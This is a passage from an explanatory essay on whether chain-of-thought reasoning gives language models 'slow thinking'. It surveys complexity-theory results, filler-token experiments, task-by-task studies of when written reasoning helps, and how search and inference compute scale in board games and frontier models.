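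A transformer with fixed precision provably gains power from a polynomial number of sequential steps, because AC⁰ is smaller than P/poly. If precision grows with the length of the text, the gain depends on TC⁰ also being smaller than P/poly, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

### What training finds

All these results are about what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters. They don't show that training will find that setting. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by training small transformers from scratch on the five-object problem and three others. Without written steps, accuracy on the five-object problem was usually about 20%, no better than guessing at random. With written steps, the models solved it well.

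The written steps also contain more information to learn from, which might have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate orders but didn't feed the orders back in as text. These models did better than those trained on answers alone, but much worse on the five-object problem than those that could read their own steps. Shallow models did well without the feedback at adding up a list of numbers modulo 7, which a circuit can do in parallel, as long as the list wasn't too long.

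The fixed number of layers can't be the whole reason for these failures. If merging the swaps in pairs takes two layers a round, an 80-layer model has room for 40 rounds. That is enough for 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, swaps, which is more than any prompt contains. If such a model loses track after a few dozen swaps, it probably never learned the merging method in training, and better training might fix that. The theorem's limit matters for large models only at enormous lengths, so a forecaster can't conclude from it that they can't track cups without writing.

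The theory also divides problems differently than psychology does. Kahneman's example of slow thinking was 17 × 24, but multiplication is in TC⁰ for numbers of any length, so in principle it needs no written steps. A patient child could follow the cups, yet that task does need written steps when the sequence of swaps is long enough, assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

Results from current models partly fit the theory's division. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on immediate answers to four-digit multiplications and to arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations, where one result feeds into the next. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% of the multiplications right but only 18.9% of the nested expressions, and Kimi K2.5 got 92.0% and 23.4%. GPT-5.5, however, got nearly everything right on both, which suggests that a model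 can easily do seven nested operations in a single pass. Its figures are less certain because its developer's interface did not let the researchers fix the start of each answer.

### Power that grows by degrees

The theorems might seem to support premise 5, that slow thinking arrives nearly all at once, because the classes in the table have sharp boundaries. But within the range of chains that matter in practice, power grows gradually. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* proves that for any reasonable chain length *r*(*n*) of at least *n*, and any ε above zero,

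CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)),

which means that the slightly longer chain solves everything the shorter one does and some further problems as well. Take *r*(*n*) = *n* and ε = 0.01. When *n* is 1,000, the longer chain has about 1,072 tokens. The theorem is about how the two lengths grow, so it doesn't promise that 72 more tokens will help with any particular question. It does rule out a chain length beyond which extra steps stop adding power.

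The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. Known links between transformers and Turing machines already showed that a transformer can solve more problems with *t*⁹ tokens than with *t*. To show that a much smaller increase also helps, the proof pads the input with meaningless symbols, which makes the chain shorter relative to the input. With this padding, if one small increase in chain length added nothing, the next would add nothing either, and so on up to *t*⁹, which contradicts the known result.

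The change in kind comes earlier, somewhere between about log *n* and *n* tokens. For a 100-token question, log *n* is about seven. GPT-3's written algebra was already longer than that, and GPT-4 could use hundreds of tokens before the first reasoning models appeared. By this measure, reasoning models extended a loop that language models already had. They could gain a great deal from using it for longer and making fewer mistakes, but the theorems give no reason to expect a sudden gain.

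### Dots instead of steps

Written steps give a model extra computation and intermediate results to read. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) separated the two by replacing the steps with rows of dots.

The main task was to say whether a list contained three items whose digits, added position by position, gave sums that all ended in 0. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters learned to answer perfectly when dots came between the list and the answer. Without dots, its accuracy on the longer lists stayed well below 100%, even after five times as many training steps.

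One dot can hold the sum of the first and second items, another the sum of the first and third, and a later layer can check all these sums against the list at once. This work happens in parallel and adds no layers, so a transformer with a polynomial number of dots still can't solve anything outside TC⁰. Dots therefore can't replace writing out the orders of the cups.

Pfau and colleagues also found the skill hard to learn. Their models learned it from training examples in which the written steps could run in parallel, but not from ordinary chains of thought, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, did no better on standard questions when given dots.

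Theorists have since described the effect of the dots more precisely. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that transformers with fixed precision can compute only part of AC⁰ without dots but all of it with them. If the precision can grow, dots let them compute all of TC⁰. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), a transformer that also loops its layers can compute more, but a chain of thought is still more powerful under the usual conjectures. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that results about dots hold for several kinds of attention and network widths, while results for transformers without dots depend heavily on these details.

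Newer models can use filler text without special training, as Greenblatt's experiments with Opus 4.5 showed. Baherwani and colleagues put the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer, which raised Opus 4.5's score on nested arithmetic from 45.8% to 57.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 51.0% to 61.7%. Several other models gained nothing, and the gains were small compared with those from written reasoning. Extra computation may not explain all of the gains. In one test with Qwen3-235B, filler helped even when the researchers stopped it from drawing on the question, so the model can't have been using the filler to work on the problem. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) reports that, among smaller models, the smallest gained the most, 12.4 percentage points, and that more than about 1,000 filler tokens made nearly all of them worse.

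*Reading Between the Dots* provides the clearest evidence that dots and steps work differently. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the network's layers in the same order of depth as in an immediate answer, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This is what the theory predicts, since only the written values let the network start again from its first layer.

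### Whether intelligence needs two processes

Riedmiller (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from complexity theory in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*. She identifies neural networks with System 1 and symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, with System 2, and argues that intelligent behaviour requires the two to interact. One of her examples is a language model that adds small numbers correctly but answers 66 instead of 64 to 6 + 58.

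A fixed number of layers is unlikely to explain that mistake, because addition is in TC⁰. The results for polynomial-length chains also weaken the case for a separate symbolic part. A transformer that reads its own output can in principle solve any problem that a symbolic program can solve in polynomial time (the class P). The theory supports a need for memory that the network can write to and read from. A symbolic system might still be more reliable or use less compute, but that depends on training and engineering.

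### What a forecaster can infer

The theory supports a forecast that written steps will help most on tasks where many small steps depend on one another and no shortcut is known, and that their advantage over an immediate answer will grow with the number of steps. Examples include running a program by hand, tracking a long series of changes, checking whether a route connects two points on a large map of one-way streets, and solving large systems of equations. The theory gives much less reason to expect help with recalling a fact, judging the tone of a review or adding up a list, where a model can do the work in parallel. Many valuable tasks mix both kinds of work, and the proportion can't be derived from the theorems.

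These theoretical results also don't show at what length a given model will fail, or when developers will teach models to use long chains well. Cost is another reason to expect gradual progress. Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that the route problem can be solved with about *n*² tokens of working, where *n* is the length of the input. A map described in 1,000 tokens would therefore need about a million. Merrill and Sabharwal consider chains of polynomial length likely to be impractical for large models. As tokens become cheaper and models make fewer mistakes per step, models should be able to solve progressively longer versions of such problems.

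## Which tasks gain from written-out reasoning

Complexity theory suggests that written steps help most on tasks where many small steps depend on one another. Premise 4, that a chain of thought gives a model slow thinking, implies more broadly that models should gain wherever deliberating helps people, and should gain little or even do worse where it doesn't. Both predict gains on a page of algebra. They differ on judging a legal argument or writing a story, which take people a lot of slow thought but don't break down into small steps with fixed rules.

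### The first prompting experiments

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved arithmetic problems at the start of a prompt and then asked a new one. The standard prompt gave only the answer to each solved problem, while the chain-of-thought prompt also gave the working, for example that Roger has 5 tennis balls, buys 2 cans of 3, and so has 5 + 6 = 11. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, adding the working raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model from 18% to 57%. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that had special training on such problems and a second model to check its answers.

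Two control experiments suggest that the content of the steps mattered, not just the extra computation. When the solved examples had a row of dots in place of the working, or gave the working only after the answer, the models did about as well as with no working.

The gains were uneven from the start. On problems that take a single operation, writing out the reasoning hardly helped or lowered the score. It added little on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. It helped with some other commonsense tests, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters gained nothing, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

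In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) left out the solved examples and added only "Let's think step by step". The table shows some of their results with a version of GPT-3.

| Test | Immediate answer | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, several operations (MultiArith) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
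| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| Easy arithmetic (SingleEq) | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| Easy arithmetic (AddSub) | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. On MultiArith, the model got 57.5% with "Let's think" and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel", about the same as with no instruction. Some apparent gains came from how the researchers asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, adding the reasoning instruction raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% with one wording of that request and lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with another.

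Citing Stanovich and West, Kojima and colleagues call intuitive single-step tasks "system-1" and slow multi-step tasks "system-2", and suggest that their prompt may draw out "system-2 itself". However, the system-1 tasks they list include translation and summarisation, which are slow work for most people. The label seems to be based on what language models already did well. If so, forecasters can't also use it to predict which tasks the models will be good at.

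The gain also grew with model size. Without the added sentence, larger models scored little better than small ones on the two main arithmetic tests. With it, the small models still failed, but scores rose steeply with size, which is further evidence against premise 5.

### A comparison across 110 papers

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with an immediate answer, containing 1,218 such comparisons in total. A chain of thought raised the average score by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, it raised the average score from 56.1% to 56.8%.

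Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but were almost zero on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, also improved, but as much as 95% of that gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

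They propose their own dividing line. A problem is "symbolic" if people agree on a natural formal system for solving it, as with 12 × 4. Asking where on a river someone could fill an upright cup is not symbolic, because there is no standard way to turn the question into formulas. This line sorts many tasks the same way as the fast and slow split, but the two differ on one of the datasets that showed little gain, which comes from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Few people could pass the LSAT on first impressions, so premise 4 predicts a clear gain there.

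Sprague and colleagues also tested how much chain of thought helps with planning and with execution. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, which is 20% too many. Planning means seeing that 48 is 1.2 times the true number, and execution means calculating that 48 / 1.2 = 40. The researchers had models write their plan as a short program or a set of logical formulas. The model then answered at once or worked through the plan step by step, or ordinary software ran the plan. For many models and datasets, having a plan accounted for less than half of the gain from chain of thought. Working through the plan step by step did better, and running it with software did best in most cases.

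A chain of thought therefore mostly helped these models keep track of intermediate results. This is close to what Evans and Stanovich mean by using working memory, so premise 4 holds in that narrow sense. But a person thinking slowly about a proof or a piece of software spends much of the time deciding what to work out, and written steps helped less with that. The models in the study wrote chains of thought because a prompt told them to, and Sprague and colleagues expected that models with more training in writing them might benefit on a wider range of tasks.

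### Tasks where thinking makes people worse

Premise 4 also implies that written-out reasoning should make models worse at some tasks. People who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it, and they do several other tasks better without deliberating. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapted six such tasks for language models. If a chain of thought is slow thinking, it should hurt performance on all six. The results for GPT-4o follow.

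| Task | Immediate answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a made-up word fits a hidden pattern | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Finding a matching face among five | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging the water level in a tilted cup | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | 80% | 87% |

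The first three carried over. In the labelling task, the model had to sort ten vehicles into two groups and was told after each guess whether it was right. One feature predicted the correct group for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified each vehicle uniquely. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it usually learned the whole list by the second or third round. With a chain of thought, it kept returning to the rule that worked for eight vehicles, and after 15 rounds it got only about eight right. People make the same mistake when an experimenter asks them to explain each case. GPT-4o could do the task with a chain of thought if the prompt firmly told it to match licence plates.

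The largest drop was between GPT-4o, which got 94.0% right with immediate answers on a subset of the made-up words, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, which got 57.7%. Guessing gives 50%. These are two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Reasoning did not lower Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the made-up words.

Liu and colleagues expected the effects seen in people to carry over less well to models on the last three tasks. People get worse at spotting an inconsistency after trying to explain it away. But the people in the original experiment had no training in logic, whereas models have read a great deal about it. People judge the tilted cup better by imagining the movement than by talking it through, and a model probably lacks that sense of movement. People also forget most of the 48 facts they have just seen about four apartments, while a model can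 re-read them all. The results still varied. Gemini 1.5 Pro became worse at spotting inconsistencies when it wrote out its reasoning, and GPT-4o gained on the apartments only when one was clearly the best. Liu and colleagues add that they had to change the tasks for models, which could also explain why some effects disappeared.

To test whether the human results were a useful guide, the researchers compared their 50 measurements with 100,000 random sets of 50 drawn from the data of Sprague and colleagues. None of the random sets had as large an average loss. Looking at where people overthink is therefore a good way to find tasks on which a chain of thought does harm. But a forecaster can't use the fast and slow split alone to tell the first three of the six tasks from the last three. That requires knowing why people fail at each task and whether a model shares the weakness. People fail at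 the face task because faces are hard to describe in words, which has little to do with whether thinking is fast or slow.

If tests of implicit social bias rely on the same kind of pattern learning as the task with made-up words, reasoning should change their results too. A later paper, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), found that it did so only in some cases and reported important limits to the parallel.

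### Reasoning models on a wider range of tests

Written-out reasoning helps reasoning models on more kinds of task than it helped models that were prompted to reason. In 2025, Epoch AI compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on the benchmarks it tracks. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks, but raised scores by more than five percentage points on most of the rest.

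Reasoning helped little on GeoBench, in which a model guesses the coordinates where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI had reportedly found that o1-preview brought little improvement in personal writing and editing either. Fiction writers plan, draft and revise, so a model with human-like slow thinking should have improved at these tasks. Epoch AI suggests that developers find it easier to train models on answers they can check, and that weak image processing may hold models back on photographs. Neither explanation covers every case. Reasoning models did clearly better on another benchmark that uses images. On AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open questions, o1 beat the non-reasoning GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI probably used more computation to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI concludes that it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given benchmark.

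The figure of a tenth also depends on which benchmarks people build. Most have definite answers that a program can mark, which favours reasoning models. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark built to include 72 domains in which thinking brings little or no benefit. These domains consist largely of factual recall and other simple queries, where premise 4 also implies no gain.

Several smaller tests from 2026 produced results that are surprising if premise 4 is true. On the letter-level tasks in *SyntaxBench* (2026), with one solved example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with thinking off and 0.819 with it on. Palindromes were among the tasks on which thinking hurt, even though checking a long palindrome is a slow, rule-based task that most people do letter by letter. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker intended, but sometimes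 led them to abandon a correct first answer on problems designed to exploit naive ideas about physics. Slow thinking should be ideal for such problems, since intuition is supposed to mislead on them.

Recognising emotions is also an exception, because it can gain from written-out reasoning even though Kahneman lists one example, hearing hostility in a voice, as fast thinking. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), thinking improved results in 12 of 14 comparisons on a test of complex emotion recognition, but it made results worse in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler judgments of whether a text is positive or negative. Task complexity predicted the gain better than whether people use fast or slow thinking for the task.

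### Inferring what other people believe

People can often work out what someone else believes quickly and without effort, but they slow down when beliefs are nested, as when they have to work out where Anna thinks Ben thinks the keys are. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models three tests of this skill. HiToM uses stories with up to four levels of nesting, ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of beliefs, desires and emotions. The table compares models without and with reasoning.

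| Models | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

Reasoning helped every pair on ToMBench and hurt every pair on ToMATO. Results on HiToM were mixed, even though its nested beliefs are the part of the study most like slow thinking in people. On the questions with four levels of nesting, Qwen3-32B solved 58 both with and without reasoning, another 49 only with it, and 39 only without it. If reasoning simply added slow thinking on top of fast thinking, the model should have solved few questions only without reasoning.

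Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning itself causes failures. On HiToM, o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest, and Qwen3-8B rose to 70.6% when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. A simpler explanation for part of this may be that some responses ran out of room before reaching an answer. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, or roughly 2,000 tokens of English. The losses on ToMATO are smaller but probably better evidence, because R1's errors there were less concentrated at that length.

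A short chain of thought helped on HiToM. Prompting DeepSeek V3 to reason step by step raised its score from 66.5% to 72.3%. This gain fits premise 4 better than the comparison between V3 and R1 does, and it suggests that the results depend on how the model reasons as well as on the task.

### Whether task labels predict success

Researchers can test the split more directly by labelling tasks "System 1" or "System 2" and checking what the labels predict. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) did this for 38 tasks and 12 models, alongside four rival schemes. These classified tasks by mental process (such as remembering or analysing), type of knowledge, type of reasoning, and whether the task has one objectively correct answer. Three language models assigned the labels by majority vote. Their agreement across the five schemes was only moderate, at 0.57 on a scale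 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

After each answer, the model rated its own confidence, effort, ability and several other qualities from 1 to 10. The researchers measured how well these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. Models gave higher effort and lower confidence ratings on System 2 tasks, and their ratings predicted failure more reliably on System 1 tasks. But all four rival schemes also divided the tasks into more and less predictable groups. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the main difference is between retrieval tasks and reasoning tasks. Among the reasoning tasks, easier ones were more predictable, while the type of reasoning made no difference.

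The System 1 and System 2 labels are therefore somewhat informative, but the study provides no evidence that they are more informative than the simpler distinction between retrieval and reasoning. It also measured how well models detect their own failures, which is different from how often they succeed or how much a chain of thought helps them. A direct test would be to label tasks under each scheme before running any model, then compare how well the labels predict the gain from reasoning.

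Until someone runs that test, the best guide is the pattern of gains. It suggests that written-out reasoning helps most when a task has agreed rules and several dependent steps. This rule accounts for the large gains on word problems and tracking shuffled objects, the small gains on single-step sums, and the flat results on law school questions, where the fast and slow split wrongly predicts gains. The rule fails on palindromes and doesn't explain why reasoning models improved on AidanBench. A forecaster using it in 2022 would have expected large gains in mathematics, logic and programming and much smaller ones in writing and everyday judgment, whereas the split suggested a jump in everything people do slowly.

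## What search and longer thinking buy

Most of these comparisons are between a model that writes out its reasoning and one that doesn't. To test premise 5, that slow thinking arrives nearly all at once, we also need to know how well models perform with amounts of deliberation in between. The first bit of deliberation might bring most of the benefit, or each extra amount might add a little more. Board games are a good place to start because researchers can control how many positions a program considers before it moves, whether one, ten or ten thousand.

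### Go and poker with the search switched off

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, has a neural network that looks at the board, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. With its search switched off, the program plays the most probable move, much as a language model gives an immediate answer. With search on, it runs many simulations before each move. A simulation follows a line of play from the current position and picks, at every turn, the move *a* with the highest value of

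Q(a) + U(a), where U(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a)).

*P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *Q* is the average assessment of the positions the move has led to. The program therefore concentrates on moves that look good or that it has hardly tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network assesses it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

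In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero against its predecessors, giving each program five seconds a move.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0) | 4,858 |
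| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |

These are Elo ratings, in which a player *d* points ahead wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. Search adds 2,130 points, so the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, draws a similar lesson from poker. In his lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), he describes a 2015 match in which Claudico, a program he helped build, lost to four top professionals over 80,000 hands. Two years later, a successor that planned during play beat top professionals. Notes on an interview with Brown in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* equate one "unit" of inference compute with making the model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. The notes don't define the unit. If it means switching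 search on, the figure is the total benefit of a search and doesn't show how that benefit builds up.

The 2,130 points in Go are also a total. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. The final program had a larger and presumably slower network, so it may have run 10,000 to 20,000 in five seconds, about four orders of magnitude more than a single evaluation of the board. If the points were spread evenly over that range, each tenfold increase in search would add roughly 500 points, and each doubling about 150. A player with a 150-point lead wins about 70% of games. The apparent leap from one kind of player to another could be 13 or 14 doublings, each bringing a modest advantage.

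This assumes that the points are spread evenly. Later results for Go suggest at least that the gains don't all come at the start. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, a program that learns how a game works instead of receiving the rules. MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, and it kept getting better at Go as the researchers raised its search time to ten seconds, a hundred times as long.

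### The curve in between

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured such a curve for Hex, starting from its lowest point. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with DeepMind's AlphaZero method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He then took networks trained on the largest board and varied how many positions they searched before each move, from 1 to 512.

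Each network's rating followed an S-shaped curve, rising steadily through the middle and levelling off towards the top. The curves for training compute had the same shape. Jones wondered whether the ratings would spike as training compute grew, since a spike might mean that the network had discovered a key insight. He found no spikes, but says this may be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later showed that a smooth formula could accurately extrapolate one of the search curves.

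Hex is a particularly good test of the analogy with psychology because *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) used the game to test a new training method explicitly based on dual-process theory. In this method, a tree search makes plans and a network generalises from them. AlphaZero divides the work in much the same way. So even in a system with separate fast and slow parts, the benefit of the slow part grew gradually.

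Search doesn't help this much in every game. On 57 Atari games, MuZero played well with a single simulation per move, improved slightly up to about 100, and then stopped improving. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training, and that MuZero's learned model of the games may be too inaccurate for long searches. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that most of MuZero's advantage came from searching during training. Switching search on after training brought only a small gain in most environments, though it was crucial in Go and in a task called Acrobot. Comparing results with search on and off can therefore understate the value of search, because the "fast" network has already learned from it.

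### Many attempts at one question

The simplest kind of search with a language model is to ask the same question many times. If the model gets a question right with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With *p* at 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100, and nearly 100% for 1,000. A hundredfold increase in compute takes the model from usually failing this question to almost always solving it. But a benchmark mixes questions of different difficulty. If it has equal numbers of questions with *p* around 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, each tenfold increase in attempts makes the next group solvable and raises the average score by about the same amount. Abrupt gains on single questions can therefore add up to a straight line when the score is plotted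 against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale.

The system still has to pick out the right answer, for example by majority vote. In an example from Brown's slides, Google's Minerva model improved from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, when its most common answer to each problem counted as its final one. The score stopped improving before 100 attempts per problem. More votes only identify the model's most common answer more reliably, so they will not help if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time.

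The alternative is a verifier, a second model trained to score answers or single steps. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes an influential 2024 study, compares several ways to use a verifier with a version of Google's PaLM 2. "Best-of-N" generates *N* complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Beam search scores several candidates for each step and continues only from the best. Beam search did better with few attempts, but its lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, and it eventually fell behind best-of-N. On easier problems it showed signs of over-optimisation, meaning that longer searches found steps that the verifier scored highly but that weren't correct. On problems of medium difficulty it kept its advantage.

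Snell also trained a model to revise its own answers. Its training included up to four revisions per answer, but its accuracy kept rising gradually beyond the fourth. Revising one answer repeatedly worked slightly better than starting afresh each time. Easy questions did best with revisions alone, and harder ones with a mix of revisions and fresh starts. By choosing the method to suit the difficulty, Snell matched or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute.

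### What a tenfold increase costs

OpenAI published a similar curve for o1 in 2024. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam rose at a constant rate with the logarithm of inference compute. If *C* is the compute per question, that means

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(C),

where *b* is the number of percentage points gained for each tenfold increase. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy can't pass 100%, and a curve that covers the whole range has to bend into an S like those in Hex.

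On such a curve, each gain of the same size costs more than the last. If a model gets half the questions right at 10 cents each and gains 10 points per tenfold increase in spending, then 60% costs $1 a question, 70% costs $10, 80% $100 and 90% $1,000. The same essay on inference scaling reports that OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 a task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. It also estimates that inference prices fall about tenfold a year. At that rate, someone who always spends 10 cents a question would gain 10 points a year from falling prices alone.

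Whether this counts as "by degrees" depends on how quickly developers move along the curve. The first tenfold increase brings as much as the fourth and takes a thousandth as much computing, so a developer who goes straight from ten tokens of reasoning to 10,000 gets the gains from three tenfold increases in one release. Brown's slides suggest that developers have moved fast but in stages, passing through the middle rows of Aschenbrenner's table of tokens. According to the slides, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and the systems of 2026 for days or weeks.

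The most thorough measurements of frontier models come from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger token budgets than usual. The models could submit an answer, reconsider and submit again, up to 999 times. When the text became too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. The table gives the average gains of six models on five benchmarks. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in token budget.

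| Benchmark | Usual budget, new budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
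| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained little because its budget rose by less than half. Its rate of gain is close to FrontierMath's, but both rates are uncertain. TerminalBench's was measured over a short range, and FrontierMath's rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models. HealthBench clearly gains almost nothing from longer runs, since a 625-fold increase in tokens added a third of a point.

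McFadyen and colleagues give a run credit from the moment the model first submits its best answer, and the run keeps that credit whatever the model submits later, so the curves can flatten but never fall. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores were lower on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Converting thinking into training

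In Hex, ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search. Since 15 is 10 to the power of about 1.2, one order of magnitude of training compute is worth 1.2 orders of inference compute. This is the exchange rate that Aschenbrenner uses in Situational Awareness. His table runs from hundreds of tokens to millions, or four orders of magnitude, and

4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3.

He rounds this to three orders of magnitude of training compute, or about three years of progress at his trend rate, and compares it "very roughly" to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

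Jones was surprised that search was not a better bargain, because he had expected compute during play to be much "cheaper" than compute in training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might arise. That reasoning carries over to language, but it doesn't fix the number. Aschenbrenner makes his conversion conditional on "a similar relationship" holding for language models, and for that several things have to be true:

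- The trade continues over the whole range. Jones went from 1 to 512 positions, which is 2.7 orders of magnitude, and Aschenbrenner needs four.
- The model already knows how to use the extra compute. Jones's networks had trained with searches of 64 positions. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at thinking for a million tokens.
- The model can tell good lines of thought from bad ones. A Hex program knows the rules exactly, and every game has a winner. A model that spends a month on a research project has no such referee.
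- The rate is about the same from one task to the next.

The last condition fails even among board games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that playing strength grew much more slowly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago than it had in Hex. MuZero's results on Atari cast doubt on the third condition, since its searches stopped helping where it probably had a poor model of the game. The rates for language in the table above range from 12 points per tenfold increase to almost none. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as regularities within a controlled family of experiments, not universal laws, and the figure of 1.2 comes from one such family.

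Snell tested the trade on language models directly, by comparing a small model that used extra inference compute with one about 14 times larger that answered without it. Both had the same total compute for training and use combined. By the usual approximations, a model with *N* parameters needs 6*N* operations for each token it reads in training and 2*N* for each token it writes in use. A model *M* times larger multiplies both costs by *M*. For the same total, the small model can therefore spend *k* times as much on each answer, where

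k = M + 3(M − 1) × (training tokens / tokens written in use).

With *M* = 14, the result depends heavily on how much people use the model.

| Tokens written in use, relative to training tokens | Extra compute per answer for the small model |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 404 times |
| The same number | 53 times |
| Ten times as many | 18 times |

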